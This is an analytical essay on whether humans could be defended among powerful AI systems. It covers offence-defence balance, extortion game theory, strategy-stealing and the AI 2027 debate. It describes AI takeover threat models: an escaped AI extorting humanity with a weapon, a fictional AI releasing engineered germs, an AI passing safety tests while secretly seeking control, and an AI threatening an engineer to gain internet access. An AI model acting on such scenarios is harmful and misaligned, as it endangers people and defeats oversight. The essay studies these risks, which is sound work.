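# Protecting humans as the weak link among powerful AI systems: what it would cost, and whether defence can keep pace with offence

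## Why humans could be the weak link

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Much of the writing about the dangers of superintelligence imagines a single system that takes over the world. A smaller body of work looks at a multipolar world, in which several powerful actors exist and none can dictate to the rest. *The Polarity Problem*, a paper that compares the two futures, suggests that people are likely to be safer in the multipolar one because they are less likely to lose their power there.

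A multipolar world still needs some way of keeping the peace. The AI systems might negotiate something like a treaty, with inspections and penalties, or they might leave one another alone because they would lose more than they gained by fighting. Either would be a cooperative arrangement, meaning an agreement or stable practice by which powerful AI systems, and any humans party to it, refrain from attacking one another.

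Suppose such an arrangement exists, with some eight billion people living under it. Perhaps humans joined it themselves, or perhaps some of the AI systems care about people and insist on their safety. An enemy who wants to hurt this group will tend to strike its least protected member, the weak link. People are harder to shield than data centres, which can sit behind fences and concrete, because people have to breathe and go to work. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made an argument of this kind, based on human fragility. If it is right, somebody has to pay to protect people for as long as the arrangement lasts, and the protection has to work every time, even though the chance of stopping every attack falls with each new attempt.

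A rival's aim could be extortion rather than killing. If it cares nothing for people, it could threaten a city to win concessions from an AI system that does care about them.

### Three kinds of attacker

One danger is that a member breaks the agreement. Its partners know that it exists, can watch its factories and can punish it, so it has to expect retaliation. But shifts in power can still make defection attractive. Mohseni (2026, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*) applies the point from the theory of war that a party growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it could get better ones. A party in decline may then prefer to fight while it still can.

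Another danger is an outsider that never joined the arrangement, such as a system that a company trained in secret or one that escaped from its developers. Many outsiders would be misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, although a misaligned system could also be inside the arrangement, waiting for an opportunity. Threats of punishment may do little to deter an outsider. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that a system that expects its developers to delete it may prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat.

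The attacker may also be a person, company or government that uses a powerful AI system as a weapon, and the system may be working exactly as its owner wishes. Otto and SammyDMartin expect takeover attempts even from systems that faithfully follow their owners, since some owners will think the world would be better off under their AI's control. At the smallest scale, the attacker is a lone individual with a grudge, and the quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much AI help improves a person's performance on a task. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers malicious use and loss of control under separate headings. It also notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

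A single attacker of any of these kinds might be enough to end the peace. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) contains a conjecture that if even one advanced agent stands to gain at least as much from confrontation as from peace, the only equilibrium involves some conflict, however peaceful the other agents are. The paper's formal results cover only one AGI facing one human party, so the claim about many agents remains a guess, though a natural one.

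The threats also differ in who may lawfully stop them. Otto and SammyDMartin observe that an AI system defending people on behalf of a company or a state must obey the law, while its enemies can ignore it. If a system has escaped its owner's control, the owner will normally agree to shut it down. If the owner is the attacker, perhaps only something like a police force may act, and only on its own territory after the attacker has broken a law.

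Partly for such reasons, some writers prefer protection that works without anyone knowing who the attacker is. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a forum discussion of an essay by Ethereum blockchain co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes this as choosing to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting down every attacker requires nearly universal surveillance under one dominant power, and a strong AI system could seize the surveillance system and use it to attack. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw defeats several layers of defence at once.

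### What the offence-defence balance means

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its classic form in 1978, in an article on why states that all want peace still arm against one another. For Jervis, offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. He asked whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its enemy spends on attack, and whether it is better to strike first with the forces already in hand. Peaceful states can all be fairly safe at the same time when defence has the advantage, but when offence has it, even a state that wants nothing from its neighbours may feel that it has to attack first.

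Most later writers define the offence-defence balance as how much a defender must spend to stop an attack, compared with what the attack costs, and treat the advantage of striking first separately. A field is offence-dominant if attacking is cheaper than defending, and defence-dominant if defending is cheaper. For a single weapon, the cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost of stopping it divided by the attacker's cost of sending it. A $100,000 interceptor that brings down a $20,000 drone has a ratio of 5, which a defender can afford only for a while.

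Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, turn the comparison into a formula. Let D be what the defender spends, A what the attacker spends, and F(A, D) the degree of success that the attacker can expect. Pick a level of success, S*. The balance is then

R(D) = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

If the defender has spent $10 million and the cheapest attack that reaches S* costs $2 million, R is 5, and a larger R means an easier attack. Everyday talk about "the" balance leaves out that the answer depends on what counts as success (S*) and on D, because the ratio can change as budgets grow.

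Older definitions of the offence-defence balance overlooked how it can change with the size of both sides' budgets. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defence, a fixed ratio implies that $6 million will just beat a $2 million defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. Attackers can walk around half a wall, so doubling the spending much more than doubles the protection. They compare this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost. Germany's successful invasion plan in the Second World War took advantage of the gap. With twice the money on both sides, the same technology might have favoured the defence.

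Whether defence can keep pace with offence depends on the weapon and the target as much as on the budget. Otto and SammyDMartin estimate that offence has a strong advantage in biology today and a moderate one in computer security, though they call these estimates speculative. The Course Correct, a blog whose author thinks the phrase "offense-defense balance" does real harm, gives the example of an invented war. Taking half of a mountainous neighbour costs the attacker three times what the neighbour pays to prevent it. Taking all of it costs only as much as preventing it, because the neighbour's small population cannot cover the whole country. Another neighbour, with long exposed coasts, has to spend twice as much as its attacker.

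The Course Correct also argues that belief in a single offence-defence balance leads people to conclude that any defensive technology makes the world safer. In its counterexample, a country walls itself off from two neighbours. One of the neighbours has a secret stock of highly contagious germs, which it has never used for fear that the disease would come back over the border. The wall removes that fear, so a purely defensive project makes one war less likely but a worse one more likely.

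A government that releases a plague endangers its own citizens, which has restrained biological warfare to some extent. An AI attacker with no human population to protect would be safe from the plague, so it would lack this restraint.

In another of the blog's examples, each of two countries finds attack cheaper than defence, so both have reason to strike first and nobody can say in advance which will be the defender. This objection has less force for human safety, because people are the ones under attack in most of the cases at issue. The Course Correct allows that the roles are fixed for some threats, such as lone bioterrorists. A confrontation with a misaligned system may be different, since humans might want to shut it down before it acts. The phrase is still usable as a cost ratio for one conflict, if the attacker, weapon, target, purpose and rough level of spending are stated. "Biology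 favours offence" is shorthand for a claim of that form, and whoever makes it should be able to supply the details.

### People and machines as targets

Several human traits raise the cost of defence relative to attack. Nobody can copy a person or restore one from a backup, though that would change with uploads, which are hypothetical running copies of people's minds on computers. People also share air, food and water, so an attacker can reach many victims at once, and victims of a contagious germ can infect others. An outbreak shrinks when its reproduction number, the average number of people infected by one case, is below 1. Some remedies treat the shared air itself, such as far-UVC, ultraviolet light of about 222 nanometres that inactivates airborne microbes in occupied rooms.

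Human biology changes slowly. An engineer can patch a software flaw and send the fix to every machine the same day. A vaccine can prepare the immune system for a particular germ, but lungs and nerves will keep their present weaknesses for generations, while an attacker can redesign the weapon. People also live nearly everywhere, so defending all of them means covering nearly the whole world.

Machines also have weak points, and these are large and easy to find. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) traces the supply chain for advanced chips through a handful of firms that cannot easily replace one another. The Dutch company ASML has a unique position in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC is central to manufacturing the chips, and a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory. The finished chips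 run in data centres that need a lot of electricity and cooling.

Drones have already hit data centres in war. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin describes how Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026. The centres held supercomputers built on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. In March, Iranian drones had hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Mint's *Decoded* points out that damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a site even if its servers are intact.

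The Amazon case also shows how AI systems and people differ as targets. By September the company had given up on restoring the data that existed only at two of the damaged sites, but most of the affected customers had their systems running again in other regions from backups or surviving copies. An AI system with copies elsewhere could likewise keep running after losing a building, but a person has no backup.

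Machines are also easier to armour. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports an estimate that a new data centre in a nuclear-hardened bunker in the United States would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building above ground, and take more than three years to build. The cost figure comes from a bunker seller and excludes servers, energy and cooling. Even so, servers can stay underground for their whole working lives, which few people would accept.

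For now machines have one more weakness, which is that they need people to build, power and repair them. In a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), an AI population that relies entirely on humans to restore it after shocks cannot eliminate them without jeopardising its own survival. The protection goes if the AI systems can restore themselves. Mohseni's model puts a number on the turning point for an AI system that does not care about people at all. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the system would keep without human help. Trade can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

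θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

where x̄ is the share of resources that keeps human labour and institutions going, and x_h is the share people need to live as well as they did before AI. If the larger of these is a tenth, trade can work until the system could manage nine tenths of its productivity alone. How capable the system is does not enter the condition directly. Mohseni assumes, and does not prove, that independence rises with capability.

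The assumption that AI systems will come to depend less on people is reasonable, though nobody knows how quickly this will happen. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open whether AI will continue to need so much hardware. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a machine economy in space that relies on Earth's factories for most of its early growth, then needs them gradually less over decades or a century. While this dependence lasts, it gives AI systems a reason not to kill people in large numbers. It does not protect against a human attacker, or against an outsider that does not expect to survive anyway.

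### Three standards of success

A successful defence can mean at least three things. The strictest standard is that no one is harmed. A looser one is that most people survive. The loosest is that humanity avoids extinction, with enough survivors somewhere to rebuild. Each standard sets a different S* in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, so the same weapon can have a different offence-defence balance under each.

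The damage from explosives is roughly proportional to leakage, the share of attacking weapons that gets through. If a thousand armed drones fly at a city and leakage is 1 per cent, ten arrive and people die. The defence has failed by the strict standard, but nearly everyone in the city lives. With a contagious germ, the damage can depend far more on what happens after the leak. Ten infected travellers who get past a border check may start an epidemic as large as a thousand would have started if the reproduction number stays above 1, but they may start nothing much if it is below 1.

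The wide spread of the human population also makes it very hard to prevent harm to someone, somewhere, but it makes extinction hard to achieve. An attacker would have to reach remote islands, polar stations and submarine crews, and the last survivors would probably take more resources to find than the first billion victims. This gives some protection against a human attacker or a short-lived outsider, but less against a superintelligence that had already beaten everyone else and could search for the survivors without hurry.

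A cooperative arrangement may need a stricter standard than the survival of the species. If its members have promised to keep people safe, an attacker can extort them by threatening one city, even when nobody doubts that humanity would survive.

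## Arguments over whether protecting humans is a disadvantage

An AI system that cares about people can be extorted with threats against them, unlike one that cares about nobody. How much this matters depends on how the two kinds of system would otherwise compare. One argument is that they should do about equally well for their size.

### Copying the other side's strategy

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. One might hope that at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would then end up serving human purposes. Jessica Taylor's argument for this is that if the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry all hundred parties should end up with equal shares, and 99 of the hundred are human.

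The symmetry depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that they can decide later how to use it, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. Much of the copying would be simple. If a misaligned system gets rich by some method, an aligned one can use the same method and pay the money into a different account. Both sides can also choose to work with those who share their values, but this works better for the side whose values are more common, so a majority can copy a minority's strategies more easily than the reverse.

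Christiano doubts that the strategy-stealing assumption is strictly true, though he thinks it is close enough to act on, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not know how to make a capable AI system serve them at all. A commenter on the essay agreed that humans who held 99 per cent of resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep them, but wondered how they would get that share, since in the cases that worried the commenter most, misaligned systems end up with most of the resources. The objection is fair, because strategy-stealing only lets each side keep the share it started with. Misaligned systems that begin with 60 per cent should finish with about 60 per cent even if people copy every move.

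### Fragile bodies and changeable minds

Human fragility is the fourth failure on the list. An AI system that serves people will usually try to keep them alive, because people want to live and need time to work out what they want and tell the AI. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips can gain an edge by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. The AI serving people cannot use the same threat, because its rival has no goal of keeping people alive.

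Christiano thinks the underlying problem is that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of a goal only if you have access to the human. An AI that wants paperclips could store its goal in a small file and keep a thousand copies, but an AI that takes its goal from living people has to protect those people too, both for their own sake and because they are the only full record of what it is meant to do.

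He qualifies the point in two ways. Values held in machines depend on complex infrastructure, and he does not guess whether this will be more or less of a liability than human dependence on ecosystems. People could also go into some kind of cold storage until the danger had passed. He thinks this extreme option would work, but that most people would hate a world that needed it and that it will almost certainly not come to that. A person in storage would be about as easy to guard as a server but could not live a life or make decisions, so storage meets only the loosest standard of success, avoiding extinction.

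An attacker can also target people's minds. If an AI defines its values as whatever a certain person wants, an enemy can change what that person wants without physically harming them. The remedy is to talk only under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano suspects that this could be a greater sacrifice than protecting people's bodies, because people would accept physical isolation from something frightening more readily than losing contact with one another. The two remedies also conflict, because people who stay at home to avoid a germ talk more through screens, where a skilled manipulator would find them easiest to reach.

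In the comments, the cryptographer Wei Dai argued that human error is another handicap. An AI that respects its users' mistakes, he said, will do worse than one that works out their real goals and pursues those with all its ability, especially if misaligned systems are about to exploit the mistakes. Christiano replied that he meant an AI that follows what people would want on reflection, such as "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the company, which leaves the AI free to choose good means. Dai remained unconvinced that such an AI could be both obedient and competitive.

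Protecting humans also takes resources that might otherwise be spent on competing for influence. If 1 per cent of the world is misaligned AI that spends everything on influencing the future, and humans spend only a tenth of what they have on it, Christiano would not be surprised to see the AI end up with 10 per cent of the influence. Suppose protection took a tenth of the human side's resources and the rest went into the contest. A human side that started with 99 per cent of all resources would have 89.1 left against its rival's 1, so its share of the resources in the contest would fall from 99 to 98.9 per cent. If the two sides started level, the human share would fall from 50 to 47 per cent. The loss grows if protection reduces investment every year. If the rival grows at 10 per cent a year and the human side at 9, the rival's size relative to the human side will be two and a half times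 what it was after a century. If the expense stays fixed while the economy grows, it soon stops mattering.

A rich majority can therefore devote a lot of resources to protection. Threats are harder to deal with, because they let a small party take far more than its share. In another of Christiano's cases, 99 per cent of agents hold one set of values and 1 per cent hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. If the threat works, the minority's share rises fiftyfold, and the majority cannot do the same. Christiano says he has no strong view about how serious this is.

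### When a threat pays

The simplest model of a threat has two people in it. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. The possible endings are:

| What happens | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
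| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, so she will not press it if she cares only about this one encounter. If Bob knows this, he can ignore her threat. The threat can work only if he thinks she might carry it out. If he puts the chance of that at p, refusing costs him $10,000 × p on average and paying costs him $1,000, so he should pay when p is above 10 per cent.

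The greater the threatened harm, the lower the probability at which giving in makes sense. An AI system that values a city a million times as highly as the concession would have reason to give in on a one-in-a-million chance that the threat was real, if it would never face another threat.

Now take Alice's side, and suppose she has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses. Let G be what she gains if he pays, C what it costs her to carry out the threat, and q the chance that he pays. The threat is worth making when qG > (1 − q)C, or

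q > C / (G + C)

With her numbers that is 500/1,500, so the threat is worth making only if Bob pays more than one time in three. If she is sure that he never pays, she can only lose money by threatening him, so she won't. This is the argument for a policy of refusing to pay. The policy does no harm as long as everybody believes it, but it does a great deal if somebody tests it.

Bob can also raise C. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a case where he has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, and she needs him to pay more than 71 per cent of the time.

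The calculation is much worse for the victim when an AI system with no human population threatens a plague. Making the germ might take a thousandth of the resources the attacker demands, so the threat would be worth making even if the chance that the victim gives in is only about 0.1 per cent. A policy of refusing would have to be almost perfectly reliable to remove the incentive. Retaliation might help, but only if the victim can find the attacker and the attacker has something to lose.

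### When refusal is hard to believe

Governments have tried refusing to give in to extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes terrorists who hold an American journalist and demand $1 million. Paying would encourage more kidnappings and make the kidnappers stronger, so refusing can be the better choice even for a government that values the journalist's life far above the ransom. The large Western powers signed a commitment not to pay, but by that account only the United States and Britain have kept it. States with less prestige at stake, or more sympathy for the hostage, pay. It is hard to be confident that any government would still refuse if a whole city were threatened instead of one hostage.

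The case for refusing a threat is weakest when the encounter will not be repeated, because the victim then has no reputation to protect. The essay imagines an AI system that asks an engineer to connect it to the internet and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later gets out some other way. The engineer does not want the AI to take over the world, but he cares much more about staying alive. He will not face this choice again, and the AI has much to gain and can probably predict him better than he can predict it. But once it had won, it would have no reason to carry out the threat. The essay suggests that without preparation most people would probably give in, and that the engineer's best chance is to make sure in advance that he can switch the system off.

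An attacker can also carry out part of a threat, for example by releasing a germ in one town, which shows that the threat is serious and makes the next refusal much harder. Dividing control among many people also makes it harder to ensure that everyone refuses. If twenty officials could each hand over what the attacker wants, and each is 99 per cent certain to refuse, the chance that at least one gives in is about 18 per cent.

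Better prediction does not settle the matter. If Alice and Bob could predict each other perfectly, Bob's fixed refusal might stop Alice from making the threat, but Alice's fixed resolve to press the button might equally lead Bob to pay. The outcome seems to depend on who commits first. Some writers think the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better one can see that the other has committed itself. That would favour humans facing an AI able to predict them, provided the humans really had committed themselves beforehand.

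An AI system acting for people might refuse to give in to threats more reliably than a government could. But its users would have to accept that it would let a city die to keep its word, and an attacker would know that many of them would want to overrule it when the time came.

A cooperative arrangement is more promising because its members can punish extortion together. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes disapproval of a particular threat from disapproval of extortion as a practice. An AI system that is indifferent to people has no reason to mind a threat against them, but it may still want to punish the threatener, since it could be the next target if threats work. However, each member would like the others to do the punishing. The most exposed members, in this case the ones who care about people, would probably contribute the most. A member confident that it will make threats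 but never receive them would have no reason to join in.

This applies only to an attacker that wants something from the victim. An attacker that wants people out of the way, perhaps because they might build a rival to it, doesn't need to bargain. A policy of refusing to bargain does nothing against it, so defenders have to stop the attack itself.

### Whether friendly systems could stop an attack

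AGIs are AI systems that match people at almost all intellectual work. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack is sometimes easier than defence, and the defenders may be short of resources. People may also not trust the good AGIs enough to give them the powers they would need. The surest defence is to keep bad AGIs from existing, which would presumably mean interfering in other people's laboratories.

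He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would make up the difference. He sees mostly drastic options left, such as forcibly preventing everyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly systems that do not accept correction from their human operators. He also considers an enormous defence system that the world might build after an AGI disaster. He thinks people probably won't do any of these things, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGIs so aggressively.

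Needing people's trust is another disadvantage of serving them, and strategy-stealing does not remove it. A misaligned system can act without anyone's permission, while a protector has to either persuade its clients first or override them. Clients who are overridden may reasonably doubt whether they can trust the system.

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* starts from a more hopeful assumption, that engineers learn to build AGIs that follow orders, but reaches a similarly bleak conclusion. The people who run the first ones like power and are unlikely to hand it over to everybody. They could use their AGI for a "pivotal act", preventing anyone else from building a rival, but they might not dare to, or the attempt might set off a nuclear war. If they do not act, AGIs spread to more and more owners, and each system will soon be able to improve itself.

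The owners are then in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. All of them would be better off at peace, but each does best by attacking first, and since the first attacker probably wins, nobody is left to punish it. Even if the rest hoped for peace, a single vicious owner could order its system to hide, build factories out of sight, improve itself there, and strike once it had a weapon that would work.

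The two halves of the argument are in tension. If the first to attack can overpower everyone, then a cautious group that gets AGI early could do the same, and the pivotal act is easier than Herd first supposed. He later added that the first groups would probably attempt one before the technology spread, even at some risk. That would replace one danger with another. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin describes a world that favours offence as constantly at risk of either catastrophe or somebody setting himself up as everyone's protector.

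Nine states now hold nuclear weapons without having destroyed one another, and Herd thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AI might manage the same for a while. Nuclear deterrence works largely because some weapons would survive a first strike and the victim would know whom to hit. An attacker that hides its factories underground or off the planet weakens both conditions. People cannot hide in the same way, so in Herd's dilemma the side with a population to protect has more reason to fear moving second.

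### One weak field or many layers

The usual answer to an unreliable defence is to add more defences. Engineers call this the Swiss cheese model because each slice has holes, but a stack of slices may have no hole that goes all the way through. Otto and SammyDMartin illustrate it with an invented logistics AI that passes its safety tests while secretly aiming to control the network it runs on. Separate monitors detect odd encrypted traffic and unexplained use of computing power, and people shut the system down in time.

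They then set out what they call the single domain theorem. If the attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails however strong it is elsewhere. They think making an extraordinarily deadly germ may plausibly be enough. Their example is an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades a person to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and then turns to extortion, threatening to fire again unless humanity obeys.

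The statement is true almost by definition, since the phrase "sufficient for takeover" assumes most of what the statement is meant to show. The example also requires the AI to win in several domains, not just one. It has to defeat computer security, then a person's judgment, then the controls on a weapon, and a defender can stop the attack at any of these steps. If the AI has an even, independent chance of success at each step, the attack succeeds one time in eight. The Swiss cheese model applies to steps that an attacker has to take in order. If the attacker can choose between alternative routes, it can take the weakest one, and strong defences on the others don't help.

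Wei Dai had made a stronger version of the argument in response to an earlier essay by Buterin. In Rob Wiblin's summary, which he put to Buterin in a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, AI would speed up research in every direction, and if even one line of research led to a weapon that favours the attacker, that might be enough to cause extinction or a massive upheaval. Humanity would need every branch of technology to favour defence, which would be extraordinary luck.

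Buterin replied that one domain favouring offence is not a failure by itself, because others that favour defence can compensate. Cannons made castles obsolete, but he thinks it unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favours the attacker more than it did a thousand years ago. One could object that nuclear weapons settle the question. He also said that secure software would "kneecap" the whole class of disasters that require an AI to hack things.

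This kind of compensation depends on the route an attack takes. An army with cannons still had to march, eat and hold the ground it took, so defenders whose walls no longer protected them could fight it elsewhere. Similarly, good software security can protect people from a germ if the attacker would have to hijack an automated laboratory or break into a firm that makes DNA to order. It does much less against an attacker who owns the laboratory. Once somebody has released a contagious germ, it spreads by breath, and software security will not slow it.

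Strength in other areas could still deter an attacker that the victim can identify and that has something to lose. Money saved on software could also pay for vaccines. But once a germ is in the air, the defences that matter are those that stop it passing from one person's lungs to another's.

Buterin has a better answer for pandemics than the example of cannons and castles. In the same interview he imagined a plague that kills 45 per cent of those infected, passes from each case to 18 others and spreads for a long time before anyone notices. He said that monitoring sewage and social media would catch it early. Filters and ultraviolet lamps would clear a room's air in about a minute instead of an hour, and nasal vaccines that people could make locally and give to themselves would follow within days. He later estimated that such measures might together cut transmission ten- to twentyfold.

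Each measure acts at a different point on the one route a germ has to take, so their effects multiply. This gives a narrower version of his reply, that a field can favour the attacker at one step and still be defensible overall. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* supports this by arguing that although the safety features of desktop machines that make DNA are hard to regulate, a pandemic is much harder to start when everyone can easily get vaccines and treatments.

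The narrower reply also has limits. Wiblin objected that human bodies can't be patched like software. Buterin's general answer was to put machines between people and the world, as some cryptocurrency wallets now do by warning their owners about likely scams. The nearest equivalent for germs is an air filter. Buterin conceded that both offence and defence could advance suddenly. Sewage monitors tuned to a known virus easily detect a modified version, but an entirely new germ is harder to detect, and he had no ready answer to a weapon built from advanced nanotechnology.

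### The dispute over AI 2027

The same disagreement took a more concrete form in April 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. In the version that ends badly, the fictional American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent both build misaligned systems, which are replaced by a single AI called Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading germs in major cities, waits until nearly everyone carries them, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill most of the survivors.

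In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin accepts the scenario's fast timetable for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He objects that the scenario gives one side godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He adds that constant genetic monitoring would make it hard for a germ to spread worldwide unnoticed.

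He aims for deterrence rather than a clean victory. If an attack is likely to fail even in part, an AI that already holds a powerful position, and therefore has a large C in the arithmetic of threats, may decide not to risk it. A full biological war waged by AI would still be extremely dangerous, and his biological measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

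Buterin names three conditions for all this to work. First, local authorities, whether human or AI, must run physical security without being controlled by Consensus-1, a condition he says "could go both ways". Second, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defences at once, which he thinks is achievable because he expects software security to favour defenders in the long run. Third, Consensus-1 must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. To counter a brilliant persuader, he would give people their own AI, slightly less capable but loyal to them. He thinks it might be enough at first for politicians, officials and some company staff to have one.

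Kokotajlo answered in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He could imagine a messy war more easily than the scenario's tidy massacre. He also agreed that a rival superintelligence friendly to people, working with a technology company, could foil any particular method of attack, including germs, in time. But he denied that such a rival would exist. In his picture, the leading companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors during 2028. By 2030 every superintelligence is misaligned, and those systems or their offshoots do nearly all the inventing. They would sabotage any protective device that stood in their way. Loyal AI advisers would not be available either, since nobody trustworthy would be left to build them.

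Buterin and Kokotajlo therefore disagree about whether the AI systems that defend people are independent of the one that attacks. Buterin assumes that the second-strongest AI is a separate party with its own reasons to protect its users. In Kokotajlo's scenario, it has merged with the attacker or shares the attacker's aims. Kokotajlo accepts much of what Buterin says about biology if the defenders are independent. If they are not, better filters do not save anyone, because the attacker supplies them.

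Some other disagreements depend on how close the rival would be. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of one another, but he expected the extra work of making a system trustworthy to delay a company by more than that. Tom Davidson replied that building physical infrastructure takes years, so a six-month delay seems tolerable. His argument is persuasive for robot armies but less so for a germ, which needs very little infrastructure. Kokotajlo also noted that the defenders would eventually have to fight. Even if nobody could hack France's power grid, France would still face the robots and drones of the two largest economies.

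AI systems from different companies would not necessarily be independent of one another. Abram Demski observed that even hundreds of leading AI companies would train their systems by similar methods on similar data. A flaw in those methods or data could make all the systems untrustworthy at once. Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably find ways to cooperate against humanity and divide what they won.

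Davidson asked why AI systems would not make deals with humans instead of conspiring with one another. One defector could inform on the rest, and people have courts and contracts to make their promises believable, while conspirators planning to break the law have little reason to trust each other. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could neither check nor enforce a bargain with a superintelligence. Finnveden thought people would probably not offer the systems a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

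Independence helps only if it leads to actual protection. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps ahead, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots. He also noted the lack of massive investment in fast defences after Covid-19. Both failures occurred even though many independent companies and governments existed.

Davidson suggested a test for a company that depends on its own AI for protective research. The company would ask the AI for its fifty best ideas, ask human experts separately for theirs, and treat any good idea that only the humans produced as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that such omissions would convince anyone, because a clever system could fund impressive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. He said it would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but in the scenario management trusts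 it.

Some equipment requires less trust in the AI that designed it. A technician can measure whether a filter removes fine particles without knowing which AI designed it, but nobody could inspect a superintelligence's vaccine as easily. Even so, one commenter imagined an attacker that first designs a germ and then sells the world filters that stop everything except that germ.

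## What keeping humans alive would cost, and why AI systems might pay

An AI system that cares only a little about people might decide that the filters, guards and shelters needed to protect them are not worth the expense. The cost of defending people is easy to confuse with the cost of leaving them alone. An AI that leaves people alone gives up some land, energy and time. Defending them takes whatever is needed to stop a determined attacker, which may be far more. Claims that human survival would be almost free for a superintelligence are usually about leaving people alone.

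### The cost of leaving people alone

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power and had no reason to keep anyone alive, their industry would probably kill everybody as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for materials. The AIs could avoid this by expanding at full speed until they had enough factories to build shelters, pausing if necessary while they moved people in, and then carrying on. Greenblatt estimates that this would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

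The delay matters because the universe is expanding, and galaxies the AIs could have reached drift out of range while they wait. If the reachable region vanishes over something like ten billion years, a month is about one part in a hundred billion of that time. This crude check fits Greenblatt's estimate that keeping people alive would reduce the resources the AIs eventually control by well under one billionth. He reckons that even giving people a whole star in the long run would take away almost nothing compared with the delay.

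He also estimates the cost of a more generous option and a less generous one. Leaving the Earth habitable, by moving more of the growth into space, might delay expansion by up to three years, though probably by less than one, and would cost something like a billionth. Scanning people's brains and keeping the people as uploads might cost about a trillionth. He later wrote that rounding people up for scanning could take about as long as rounding them up for shelters, in which case uploading would save little.

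Many people would not regard all of this as survival. Greenblatt counts an upload made without consent as a death, unless the person would accept it on reflection, and he says the same of a copy that nobody ever runs. An AI with a slight wish to keep people alive could satisfy it by keeping them in shelters on a ruined planet.

Christiano had reached similar figures in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. A trillionth of what humanity has today is about $100 a year. He pointed out that most societies would spend much more than that on many goals, including kindness to strangers and respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

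### Why a tiny cost might not save people

Greenblatt lists several cases in which people would die even though the AI slightly preferred them alive. In one, the AI is impatient. If it values everything 1 per cent less for each month it has to wait, it loses 1 per cent of that value from a month's delay, which is ten million times a billionth. He adds that an impatient AI would be less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to accept a deal.

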